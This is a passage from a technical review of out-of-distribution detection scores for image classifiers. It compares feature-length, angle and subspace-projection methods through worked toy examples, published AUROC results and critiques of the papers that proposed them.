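ANG++ = 1 − (Σ_{i∈P} w_ki u_i) / (‖w_k‖₊ ‖u‖₊)

The lengths ‖w_k‖₊ and ‖u‖₊ are also computed over only the positions in P. ANG++ is zero when the features in P are proportional to their weights, whereas ANG can't reach zero in a ReLU network.

A network with three classes, five features and no biases shows what the restriction does. Its class weights are

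w_1 = (4, 1, 1, −3, −3)
w_2 = (−2, 3, −4, 1, 2)
w_3 = (−2, −4, 3, 2, 1)

They add up to zero, as trained weights do. The following inputs all have the logits 8, −4 and −4, so MP, entropy and T1000 can't tell them apart:

| Input | u | ACT | ACT+ | NORM | NORM+ | ANG | ANG++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −8 | −8 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| B | (0, 4, 4, 0, 0) | −8 | −8 | −5.7 | −5.7 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
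| C | (3.5, 0, 0, 1, 1) | −8 | −14 | −3.8 | −3.5 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Input A contains only the main feature of class 1. Input B contains two features that each support one rival class and rule out the other, so the classifier predicts class 1. Input C contains the main feature of class 1 and features that count against it, like a photograph of a cat sitting on a lorry. ANG gives both B and C high values. ANG++ gives a high value only to B, the input it was designed to detect.

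ACT+ fails to detect B because, with non-negative features, the sum over positive weights equals w_k·u plus the amount the negative weights subtract. Any input with a high logit therefore has a positive sum at least as high. If two inputs have the same w_k·u, ACT+ scores the one with more evidence against its predicted class as more familiar, as it does with C.

This evidence seems useful in the DenseNet, where the median positive sum falls by 24% from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet (from 11.5 to 8.8), while the median projection falls by 40%. In Begon and Geurts's experiments, the positive-part versions helped more clearly on ImageNet than on the CIFAR datasets.

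### Why unfamiliar inputs might have weaker features

Pearce and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to have short, misaligned features because a deep network filters out everything except the patterns that distinguish its classes. The convolutional layers do this by sliding small grids of weights across the previous layer's output. Each grid responds most strongly where the pattern beneath it matches its weights. Missing patterns therefore make u short, and unusual combinations of patterns turn it away from every class weight.

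To check this, they measured the length of u and its largest cosine with any class weight in ResNet-18 networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both quantities tended to be lower on OOD inputs. They also expected deeper networks to filter better, because later layers respond to larger parts of the image. With digits as ID data and clothing as OOD data, and vice versa, accuracy soon stopped improving as they added layers, but OOD detection continued to improve.

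The filter only needs to be selective enough for its task. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, it consistently classified handwritten digits as boots with high confidence. Presumably it could tell boots from the other two kinds by a simple pattern that digits also contain.

Broader training might prevent such coincidences. In one test, an EfficientNet, an image network already trained on ImageNet, was trained further on each of five small datasets. MP then had an average AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 87.7% for the ResNet-18 networks. But the five datasets contained satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves, which differ from one another far more obviously than CIFAR-10 does from CIFAR-100, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the earlier training.

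Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, give another reason for the difference in length. Training features spread out from the origin to form the equally spaced arrangement of neural collapse, while nothing pushes OOD features outwards. However, equal spacing concerns angles and can exist at any scale. The pressure towards longer features comes instead from the cross-entropy, which falls as the gaps between logits grow. *BootOOD* (2025) points to a more direct consequence of collapse, that feature lengths become consistent across classes. This would make an unusually short feature easier to recognise, but collapse equalises lengths measured from the global mean, whereas NORM measures them from zero.

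### Feature length as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that feature length is itself a kind of confidence. They measure length by ‖u‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the features. Their argument covers any hidden layer, and for the last one it goes as follows:

1. Replace every class weight by its sign, +1 or −1. This gives a cruder classifier, whose logit for class k is the sum of the features with positive weights minus the sum of those with negative weights.
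2. Training aligns u with the weights of its class. If the alignment is good enough, the active features (those above zero) all have positive weights for that class, and nothing is subtracted.
3. The cruder classifier's logit for the class then equals ‖u‖₁. No class can have a higher one, so ‖u‖₁ is its largest logit.

With non-negative features, the difference between the two quantities is

‖u‖₁ − (hidden logit of class k) = 2 Σ u_i, summed over the features whose weight for class k is negative

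The account is thus inexact only because of the features that ACT+ leaves out. For inputs A, B and C above, ‖u‖₁ is 2, 8 and 5.5, while the hidden logit of class 1 is 2, 8 and 1.5, so the two are equal for A and B. However, the hidden classifier gives B a logit four times as high as A's, while the actual classifier gives both the same logit, because replacing weights by their signs makes the weak evidence in B count as much as the strong evidence in A.

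Park and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that the difference between ‖u‖₁ and the largest hidden logit shrank during training, as did the number of mismatched signs. This supports the equality on ID inputs. The theorem implies that OOD features are shorter if the hidden classifier has sufficiently low logits on them, but Park and colleagues rely on more general theories of classifiers to argue that the logits are that low.

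The hidden classifier doesn't need meaningful classes. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of labels: the true classes, a separate class for every image, a separate class for every image and its altered copies, random binary labels, and one label for everything. Feature length separated OOD images from the training images in every network except the last, which had no classes to distinguish. It also separated OOD images from new ID images, but only when the training images that shared a label were related, as with the true classes or altered copies. A long feature can therefore indicate that the network has learned to tell images like the input apart, whatever the labels mean.

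They also noticed that length misses inactive features. A typical ID image activates fewer features than an OOD image does, and features at zero add nothing to ‖u‖₁. Their negative-aware norm, NAN, divides ‖u‖₁ by the number of active features, which gives the average strength of the active ones. It requires no data or constants, so it fits the sample-free setting. The effect on AUROC was large on ImageNet and small on CIFAR-10:

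| ID data | ‖u‖₁ | NAN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 58.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 92.4% | 94.9% |

On the same ImageNet network, MP had an AUROC of 86.9% and the largest logit 90.1%. Park and colleagues trained this network's feature extractor with a contrastive loss, which directly pulls images of the same class together, and added the softmax layer afterwards. The result may therefore not hold for an ordinary classifier. NAN also depends on exact zeros. If a network's features are small but not zero on ID images, dividing by the number of nonzero features no longer helps.

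### What a longer feature does to the logits

Begon and Geurts did not expect NORM to be sufficient alone, because a feature vector with a large norm may raise all the logits at once. This can't literally happen in a network whose logits always sum to almost zero, because some must fall when others rise. Increasing the norm of u without changing its direction multiplies every w_j·u by the same factor, making positive values larger and negative values more negative.

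Leaving out the biases, Pearce and colleagues write the top probability as

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^(−‖u‖ (‖w_k‖ cos α_k − ‖w_j‖ cos α_j)))

where α_j is the angle between u and w_j. The length of u multiplies every gap, just as dividing by a temperature does, so doubling ‖u‖ has the same effect as halving T. For any class weights, a longer vector in the same direction gives a more confident prediction.

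A stronger objection to NORM is that it ignores direction. A feature vector that produces logits of 5, 5 and −10 gives the first two classes 50% each, and lengthening it doesn't break the tie, yet NORM rates the input as more familiar as the vector gets longer. Ignoring direction also limits both explanations of feature length. Under the filtering account, an image that strongly contains patterns from several classes can have a long u without resembling any of those classes. Under the hidden-classifier account, ‖u‖₁ overstates the confidence whenever active features count against the predicted class. After their experiments, Begon and Geurts concluded that NORM and NORM+ don't carry the right information.

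Confidence can rise even as the cosine between the feature vector and the predicted class's weight falls. Pearce and colleagues give an example with three class weights, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The feature vector (1, 0) points in the same direction as the third weight and gets a probability of 66.5% for that class. Turning it to (0.9, −0.44) lowers the cosine to 0.90 but raises the probability to 70.0%, because the vector moves away from the first class's weight. These weights don't add up to zero, so a network trained with weight decay wouldn't have them.

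For equally spaced weights, Pearce and colleagues show that turning u away from its class weight lowers the confidence. They prove this for two and three classes and argue it for many. The result applies to turning a single vector, so angle and confidence can still rank two different vectors differently. For example, three weight vectors of length 1 can lie in a plane at 120° to one another. A feature vector of length 10 in that plane, at 50° to the first weight and 70° to the second, has a cosine of 0.64 with the first weight and a top probability of 95%. Another feature vector of the same length, tilted out of the plane, has cosines of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3 with the three weights and a top probability of 99.98%. The first feature vector is therefore more familiar than the second by ANG but less familiar by MP.

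Pearce and colleagues summarise the roles of length and angle in one formula. They assume equally spaced weights of length c, and that u has a cosine of −1/(K − 1) with every class except the predicted one:

p_k ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−c‖u‖ (cos α + 1/(K − 1))))

In their reading, ‖u‖ measures how strongly the image contains the learned patterns, and cos α measures how familiar their combination is. The DenseNet figures allow a rough check of the formula. The average logit of 10.2 and median projection of 4.28 imply a weight length of about 2.4. For a typical Tiny ImageNet picture, with length 6.02 and cosine 0.42, the formula gives an MP of about 0.004, but the measured median was 0.11. This is probably because OOD features tend to lie between classes, whereas the formula gives every class except the predicted one the same logit. MP depends on how close the runner-up is, which neither length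 nor angle measures.

### Weighing length and angle separately

PROJ is the product of the feature vector's length and its cosine, so a 10% decrease in either lowers the score by 10%. In the DenseNet, lengths vary by roughly 10% either side of the median among ID images but hardly differ between ID and OOD images, so multiplying the cosine by the length mostly adds noise.

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the two factors separately. They used a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged the AUROC over six sets of OOD images. They also trained versions with focal loss, which concentrates training on difficult examples, and with centre loss, which adds a penalty for features far from their class mean:

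| Training loss | Length | Cosine | Largest logit | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.9% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Focal | 43.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| Cross-entropy and centre | 64.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 80.3% |

The cosine alone does as well as the largest logit, or slightly better. The last column is the paper's score, λ · cosine + length, which improves on both, even in the network trained with focal loss, where length alone ranks inputs worse than chance. This is possible if OOD features are often longer overall, but shorter than ID features with a similar cosine. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this score had an AUROC of 87.3%, compared with 86.6% for the largest logit.

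The sum requires data because Zhang and Xiang first divide each part by its total over ID inputs and then tune λ on Gaussian noise. The cosine alone needs neither step. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also uses only the cosine, but reports better detection after replacing w_k with the class's mean training feature. In a ReLU network the two vectors point in different directions, and ID features gather around the mean rather than w_k. Computing the mean requires training data, so this replacement isn't possible with only the network.

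Zhang and Xiang found that feature length detects OOD inputs much better when the last layer is a cosine classifier, in which each logit is a constant (40 in their case) times the cosine between u and the class weight. With ordinary cross-entropy, this change raised the AUROC of length from 56.9% to 76.4%, and adding centre loss raised it to 89.9%. They suggest that an ordinary classifier can reduce its loss by lengthening the features of easy examples while neglecting difficult ones, which would make the lengths of ID features uneven.

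The improvement is also evidence about why OOD features are short. The cross-entropy of a cosine classifier doesn't depend on the length of u, so it can't reward long features on training inputs. Length still separates ID from OOD inputs, which suggests that this reward is not the whole explanation and fits the filtering account better. The final method takes the cosine from one such network, trained with focal loss, and the length from another, trained with centre loss. It reached 91.6% on CIFAR-100 and 93.2% on ImageNet. Both networks must be trained from scratch, so the method can't improve a classifier that someone else has released.

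### Centring the features

Under neural collapse, the class weights align with features measured from the global mean m of the training features. Liu and Qin build their detector, NCI, on this centred alignment. In their sign convention, where a high score means ID, it is

NCI = ‖w_k‖ cos(w_k, u − m) + α ‖u‖₁

Here α is a constant and not an angle. The first term is a centred version of ANG, multiplied by the length of the class weight vector. Liu and Qin include that length because classes with longer weight vectors tend to have larger decision regions and more spread-out features. The second term adds feature length. They tested the parts on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with five sets of OOD images:

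| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| MP | 81.6% |
| ‖u‖₁ | 78.9% |
| Centred cosine | 83.3% |
| Centred cosine × ‖w_k‖ | 84.4% |
| NCI | 88.6% |

The gain of 1.1 points from the weight length suggests that the class weights of this network are not all equally long. If so, PROJ loses useful information here by leaving out the weight length. Adding ‖u‖₁ brought a further 4.2 points. Adding the ordinary length ‖u‖ instead, as used in NORM, brought only 1.4 points.

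The benefit of the length term varied by network. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.5% with or without the term. The term added 0.4 points on ViT and 2.1 on Swin v2, two transformer networks trained on ImageNet. Liu and Qin attribute the large gain on the ResNet-50 to the weaker clustering of its ID features, which makes the angle less reliable by itself. Together with Zhang and Xiang's results, this means the best weight for length depends on the network. PROJ, ACT and the logit fix that weight without tuning, and an operator without data can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

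The scores in this section need the following data in addition to the trained network:

| Score | Data needed |
|---|---|
| NORM, ANG, PROJ, ACT and the positive-part versions | None |
| NAN | None |
| Cosine with the class mean | Labelled training inputs, for the class means |
| Weighted sum of Zhang and Xiang | ID inputs for the scaling, and noise for tuning λ |
| NCI | Training inputs for m, and noise for tuning α |

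Noise is easy to generate, but tuning a constant on it still requires ID inputs, because one has to measure how well the constant separates them from the noise.

NCI's mean m may be easier to replace than its tuned constant. If the classes are symmetric enough that w_k·m is the same for all of them, each of these products must be zero, because the class weights sum to zero. Subtracting m then leaves w_k·u unchanged and affects only the length by which the cosine divides it. This makes m a part of u that is orthogonal to every class weight and adds to the length of u without affecting any logit. Projecting u onto the space spanned by the class weights removes everything orthogonal to them, so this part can be removed without knowing m.

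## Projection on the space spanned by all class weights

PROJ compares a feature vector with the weights of one class. One can also compare it with all K class weight vectors at once, by projecting it onto their span, the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding them. This splits u into two perpendicular parts:

u = u_S + u_N

Here u_S is the point of the span nearest to u, and u_N is the remainder. Since u_N is perpendicular to every class weight vector, w_k·u_N = 0 for every class, and

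z_k = w_k·u_S + b_k

No logit depends on u_N, so a change in u_N doesn't affect MP, entropy, T1000, PROJ or ACT. It can affect NORM and ANG, because both depend on the length of the whole vector.

The number of dimensions outside the span of the class weights depends on the number of features and classes. K class weights that add up to zero span at most K − 1 dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, which leaves at least 1,049 dimensions outside the span. ViT-B/16 has 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so its weights can span the entire feature space.

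### What the gradient implies about ID features

The gradient of the loss with respect to u is Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k. This is a weighted sum of the class weight vectors, so it lies in their span for any input and any label.

Training doesn't necessarily put ID features in the span of the class weights. It would if it could adjust each feature vector u directly and a penalty (μ/2)‖u‖² kept u short. Setting the total gradient to zero would then give u = (1/μ) Σ_k (y_k − p_k) w_k, which lies entirely in the span. Without the penalty, u_N, the component of u orthogonal to the span, would keep its initial value.

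In practice, training adjusts parameters that all inputs share. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the feature vector u with respect to those parameters, and let g be the gradient above. A small gradient step of size η on one example changes its feature vector by about −η J Jᵀ g. This change can lie partly outside the span even though g lies in it, so training can change the remainder u_N even though the gradient formula shows that the loss doesn't depend on it. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether u_N is small.

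In a ReLU network, the remainder of an ID feature is probably not small. Zhu and colleagues note that the global feature mean is zero when the features are completely free, but may be nonzero otherwise. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) finds that the class means of a two-layer network become perpendicular to one another. If they also have equal lengths, the classes are symmetric and the global mean m is again perpendicular to every class weight, so the remainder of each class mean is m. With ten classes, the length of m is 1/√10, or 32%, of the length of a class mean. In Begon and Geurts's DenseNet, a typical CIFAR-10 test image had a cosine of 0.69 with its predicted class, so the remainder could be as much as 72% of the length of u.

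Measurements show that training features occupy few dimensions. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that the features of a ReLU network had rank 2 after training on two CIFAR-10 classes using gradient descent with momentum. But two weight vectors that sum to zero span only a line, so one of the two feature dimensions would lie outside their span.

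In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured remainders in ResNet-50 networks trained on eight narrow datasets, such as satellite images or tissue samples. The average remainder was longer for OOD inputs than for ID inputs in 38 of 40 tests. They computed the subspace from the main directions of variation in the training features, so the result doesn't apply directly to the span of the weights. They also argue that training on narrow datasets suppresses the other directions for both ID and OOD inputs, which would leave little to detect in those directions.

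### Null-space analysis

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, based a detector on this split. The null space of a weight matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero, which for the last layer is the set of all possible remainders. They demonstrate the danger by adding noise to an image in such a way that a person would see a heavily corrupted picture while the network can't distinguish it from the original. Their score, NuSA, is

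NuSA = ‖u_S‖ / ‖u‖

This is the cosine of the angle between u and the span. It can't be lower than the cosine with w_k that ANG uses, because w_k is in the span.

Cook and colleagues added NuSA to the training loss, summed over the fully connected layers, rather than applying it to a finished network. Their paper contradicts itself on whether training inputs should have a low or high ratio. Minimising the printed loss lowers their ratio, in line with the stated aim of pushing them into the null space, but the test procedure rejects inputs whose ratio is too low. In their experiments, a small network trained on features of five CIFAR-10 classes had to detect the other five. NuSA did better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than three others, including one based on nearest neighbours.

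In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) turned the ratio into a score for trained networks. They first subtract from u a vector computed from the weights and biases, chosen so that the logits need no bias term. The score is sample-free because it requires only the last layer. On a BiT network trained on ImageNet, it detected photographs of textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 79.8% for MP and 81.7% for the largest logit. It did worse on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. They attribute this to the score omitting information about which class an input resembles, since telling species apart depends on fine differences between classes.

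### ClaFR

ClaFR, the detector of Wang, Lu and colleagues mentioned at the start for its privacy motive, uses the length of the projection instead of the ratio:

1. Write the K class weight vectors as the columns of a matrix W.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of W. This gives perpendicular directions q_1, q_2, … of length 1 in feature space, each with a singular value σ_i. The square of σ_i is the sum of (w_k·q_i)² over the classes, so a large σ_i means that the class weights extend far in that direction.
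3. Sort the directions by singular value and keep the first m, where m is the smallest number whose singular values make up more than 90% of the total.
4. For a test input, compute √((q_1·u)² + … + (q_m·u)²), the length of u's projection onto the directions kept. A short projection marks the input as OOD.

The paper calls the 90% a share of explained variance, but its rule sums the singular values rather than their squares, which would correspond to variance.

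In the idealised optimum, the class weights are equally long and equally spaced, so all K − 1 nonzero singular values are equal. With ten classes, the rule then keeps all nine directions. With a thousand, it keeps 900 of 999, and the choice of which 99 to drop is arbitrary because their singular values are the same. The rule can be informative only to the extent that the network departs from this geometry.

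### Length, error and angle

Consider a network with three features, no biases and two classes:

w_1 = (2, −1, 0)
w_2 = (−1, 2, 0)

The sum here is small but not zero, because two vectors that add up to exactly zero would span only a line. The singular values are 3, in the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, and 1, in the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The first is only 75% of the total, so ClaFR keeps both. The span is the plane of the first two features, and the third feature is the remainder.

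| Input | u | Logits | Projection on predicted class | ClaFR's projected length | Length of remainder | NuSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 3) | 8, −4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3 | 0.80 |
| B | (2, 0, 0) | 4, −2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | (4, 0, 8) | 8, −4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 8 | 0.45 |
| D | (3, 3, 0) | 3, 3 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0 | 1.00 |

Wang, Lu and colleagues derive their score from the reconstruction error, the distance between u and its projection, on the assumption that subspace projection loses more of an OOD feature. They then replace the error with the projected length, which they present as a simpler form of the same quantity. By Pythagoras' theorem,

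error² = ‖u‖² − (projected length)²

If all feature vectors have the same length, a longer projection means a smaller error, and the two scores rank inputs identically. Otherwise they can disagree. Input A looks more familiar than B when judged by projected length, but it has a larger error. A and C have equal projected lengths and very different errors. Since feature vectors in real networks typically vary in length, the argument about reconstruction doesn't justify ClaFR's score.

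The published pseudocode scales the feature vector to length 1 but then computes the score from the unscaled vector. Using the scaled vector would give the NuSA ratio, restricted to the directions kept, and would make the derivation valid. The paper's formula for the final score also uses the unscaled vector, so the reported results were presumably computed from it too.

Input D shows another weakness, since it has the longest projection of the four although the classifier gives its two classes equal probability. Its feature vector points in the direction (1, 1, 0), which raises both logits equally and so doesn't affect the probabilities. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) reports that in many trained networks, the direction with this property almost coincides with the direction of the smallest nonzero singular value. This fits the near-zero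 sum of the weights, because weights that hardly extend in a direction have a small singular value there. The paper also reports that the training features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 varied strongly along this direction. Projection treats all the directions it keeps equally, however small their singular values. Dropping the smallest singular values therefore saves computation and can also remove a direction that lengthens the projection but barely affects the probabilities. In the example, a 70% threshold would keep only the first direction and reduce D's projected length from 4.2 to zero.

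### Results and the 90% threshold

Wang, Lu and colleagues justify 90% by common practice in dimensionality reduction. They also tried other values on the ImageNet ResNet-50, using the same five sets of OOD images as in their main comparison, and found consistently good results between about 80% and 95%. The test data may therefore have influenced their choice of 90%, but tuning could have helped only slightly because results were similar across that range.

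These are the AUROCs on that network. ImageNet-O is a set of images selected because they fool OOD detectors:

| OOD images | MP | Largest logit | ClaFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 93.8% | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| SUN | 84.6% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| Places | 84.3% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Textures | 84.9% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 62.3% | 69.9% | 78.4% |
| Published average | 82.0% | 85.4% | 89.3% |

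ClaFR's five values average 89.2%. Its average FPR95 was 41.8%, compared with 58.0% for MP. Most of its advantage over the largest logit comes from Textures and ImageNet-O, and it was slightly worse on Places.

Wang, Lu and colleagues trained this ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss, as Park and colleagues did with theirs, so its features may be unusually well clustered. Their other ImageNet network, a MobileNet with publicly released weights, is closer to what an operator would have. ClaFR had an average AUROC of 83.6% on that network, compared with 73.3% for MP and 80.5% for the largest logit.

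The margins were smaller on the CIFAR datasets, where they used a ResNet-34, also trained contrastively:

| ID data | OOD images | MP | Largest logit | ClaFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.5% | 92.2% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.6% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.8% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 84.8% | 84.6% | 90.4% |

For the CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 images, ClaFR's FPR95 was 87.5%, slightly worse than MP's 85.8%.

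The class weights don't span the whole feature space in any of these networks, so the results don't show how ClaFR performs when they do, as can happen in ViT-B/16. In that case, the projection of u onto the full span is u itself, and its length gives the same ranking as NORM. With the 90% rule, ClaFR would measure the length of u without its components in the weakest directions. It could then fail as GradNorm did on networks whose OOD features are longer than their ID features.

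### Reading the remainder with training data

ClaFR ignores the remainder, whereas ViM treats a long one as a sign of an OOD input. Up to a change that doesn't affect the ranking, its score is

α · (length of the residual) − energy

ViM's residual is the part of u outside the main directions of variation in the training features. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate these directions from 200,000 training images. The main directions can include some that ID features share but that lie outside the span of the class weights, such as the direction of the global mean. ViM also uses training data to set the constant α, which makes the average scaled residual equal to the average largest logit so that neither term dominates the other.

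On the BiT network, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four sets of OOD images, compared with 84.1% for the residual alone and 78.5% for the energy score. ViM's AUROC was 98.9% on textures, which had the longest residuals, and 89.3% on iNaturalist, which had the shortest.

*NECO* (2023) also takes its subspace from training features, but divides the projected length by the full length, as NuSA does. Its theoretical argument assumes that OOD features are on average perpendicular to the ID class means. That the ratio is zero for the mean OOD feature follows almost directly from this assumption.

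The direction of the remainder is informative as well. Zöngür and colleagues split the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 using the singular value decomposition of its weights. They put the strongest directions in one part, and the weakest directions and the null space in the other. They then scored each test input by its cosine similarity to the most similar features in a tenth of the training set:

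| Part of u compared | AUROC, OOD images close to ImageNet | AUROC, OOD images far from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest directions | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| All of u | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Weakest directions and null space | 67.5% | 92.7% |

The part that barely affects the classifier's decision was the most useful for detecting distant OOD images. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training changes this part little from its random initialisation, so it still reflects general properties of the image. This explanation is uncertain because the parameters are shared. The advantage also depends on the network. On a MobileNet, the same score averaged 76.2%, below MP's 78.4%, although it reached 96.4% on textures.

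Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split u differently, into its projection on w_k and a remainder perpendicular to w_k. They describe the remainder as what the classifier discards, but other class weights usually have components perpendicular to w_k, so the remainder can affect their logits. CORE computes the cosine between the remainder and its average direction for training images of the predicted class, then adds this cosine to the energy score. About 13 training images per ImageNet class are enough to estimate these average directions. CORE also needs the mean and standard deviation of both scores on training data to put them on the same scale.

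CORE had an average AUROC of 84.9% over five networks, compared with 80.6% for energy alone and 81.6% for ViM. The cosine alone beat energy on all three ImageNet networks, including ViT-B/16, where it had 82.3% against 79.3%. If the 1,000 class weights of ViT-B/16 span its 768 dimensions, one can recover u exactly from the logits. Methods based on logits would then have access to this signal, although Yang, Kim and Bahk call it invisible to them. In that case, the improvement on ViT-B/16 must come from using the logits differently and from knowing the average directions of the training images.

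## Test inputs on which the indicators disagree

Apart from ODIN, every sample-free indicator so far depends only on the feature vector u and the last layer, so one can compare them by hand on a classifier with two features and three classes. Take these class weights and no biases:

w_1 = (2, 0)
w_2 = (−1, √3)
w_3 = (−1, −√3)

The weights have length 2, lie 120° apart and add up to zero. The training features of each class cluster around a centre at distance 3 from the origin, in the direction of the class weight. If the classes are equally common and every training feature lies exactly at its centre, these weights satisfy the last layer's optimality condition for λ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. (Features can be negative here, unlike those of a ReLU network.)

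| u | Logits | MP | H | T1000 | NORM | ANG | PROJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a class centre | 6, −3, −3 | 0.00025 | 0.0025 | 0.66466 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.66633 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (9, 0) | 18, −9, −9 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.66064 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| (3, 5.2) | 6, 6, −12 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.66467 | −6 | 0.5 | −3 |

(The 5.2 stands for 3√3, which puts the last input exactly on the boundary between classes 1 and 2.)

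Every indicator except ANG flags (0.5, 0), which points in exactly the right direction but is too short. The input (3, 5.2) lies on the boundary between two classes, and MP, H and ANG are all high there. PROJ has the same value there as at the class centre, and T1000 differs only in the fifth decimal place. NORM rates the input as more familiar than the centre because the input is twice as long. MP and H rank the two inputs in opposite orders, with MP higher at (3, 5.2) and H higher at (0.5, 0), where all three classes have a substantial probability.

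The input (9, 0) is three times as far out as any class centre, yet every indicator except ANG rates it as safer than the centre, and ANG is zero for both. Combining the indicators can't help, because none of them flags the input.

### Six places an input can land

Begon made a similar comparison by plotting the indicators of a three-class softmax classifier over a plane and marking six sites. The plots also included the size of the loss gradient and the distance to the class centres. Here is Begon's reading of them:

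| Site | Position | What flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near the origin | Most indicators, but perhaps not ANG or the loss gradient |
| 2 | Inside a class | Nothing |
| 3 | In the direction of a class, but further out | Distance to class centres |
| 4 | Near a boundary, in a region without classes | Not discussed |
| 5 | Far from every class, slightly further out than the class centres | MP, H, ANG, distance to class centres and, less clearly, the loss gradient |
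| 6 | On a boundary, further out than the class centres | Distance to class centres |

The inputs (0.5, 0), (3, 0), (9, 0) and (3, 5.2) correspond to sites 1, 2, 3 and 6. Begon's reading is too pessimistic about MP and H at site 6. Two classes have equal probability on a boundary, so MP is at least 0.5 there, however far out the input lies. But MP falls quickly on either side. In the classifier above, moving 2.4 units from (3, 5.2), perpendicular to the boundary, lowers MP to its value at a class centre.

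Begon found that T1000, PROJ and the energy score miss site 5. The wider the angle between the class weights, the farther out an input must be for this to happen. A feature vector midway between two class weights separated by an angle θ has a cosine of cos(θ/2) with both, so it must be 1/cos(θ/2) times as long as a class centre to have the same projection. This factor is 2 for three equally spaced classes and 1.5 for ten.

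Distance to the nearest class centre is zero at (3, 0), 2.5 at (0.5, 0), 5.2 at (3, 5.2) and 6 at (9, 0), so it ranks all three unusual inputs above the centre. It succeeds at site 3 because it increases on both sides of the centre, whereas the sample-free indicators either keep falling along a class direction or stay constant. One could also reject inputs with unusually low NORM or PROJ, but this requires knowing the usual range.

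The class weights give the directions of the centres but not their distances from the origin. In the idealised classifier, someone who knew λ could work out the distance L from the weight formula, which here becomes

2λ = L / (e^(3L) + 2)

With the λ given above, L = 3 is the only solution at which the classifier is confident. In a real network, difficult examples dominate the weight formula, so the formula doesn't give the length of a typical feature vector. Finding the centres therefore requires training data.

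Site 2 defeats distance as well, since no function of u can separate inputs with the same features.

Begon argues that ID inputs can't land at sites 1 and 5 if the classifier is good, and that they rarely land at sites 3 and 6, because the loss gradient vanishes before training moves features that far. It is less clear where OOD inputs land. Most methods, Begon notes, rest on the implicit assumption that they fall between sites 1 and 5, usually nearer to site 1, and he doubts whether sites 3 and 6 occur in practice. In the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the features of a typical Tiny ImageNet picture were almost as long as those of a CIFAR-10 picture but much less well aligned with the predicted class, which is closest to site 5 in length and angle. Begon also warns that intuitions from two dimensions may fail in a real feature space, which has hundreds.

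### Confidence far from the training data

Some inputs certainly reach site 3. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that one can find them by multiplying almost any input by a large enough number. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, z = Vx + a. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. For almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is then a factor α and a class k such that

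p_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and p_k(αx) tends to 1 as α grows. The proof has three steps:

1. As α increases, αx moves along a straight line. The line can't leave a convex region and come back, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one of them.
2. In that region, the logit of class j is α(v_j·x) + a_j, where v_j is row j of V. Since the rows differ, one class k has the largest v_j·x for almost every x.
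3. The gap between the logit of k and every other logit then grows in proportion to α, so the softmax gives k all the probability in the limit.

Raising the temperature doesn't prevent this. At T = 1000, the gaps have to be a thousand times larger to give the same confidence, and a larger α makes them so. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN makes the problem worse by first moving the input towards higher confidence. The feature vector is also linear in α in the final region, so its length grows without limit while its direction converges. ANG therefore approaches a constant, which may be high or low, as NORM goes to minus infinity.

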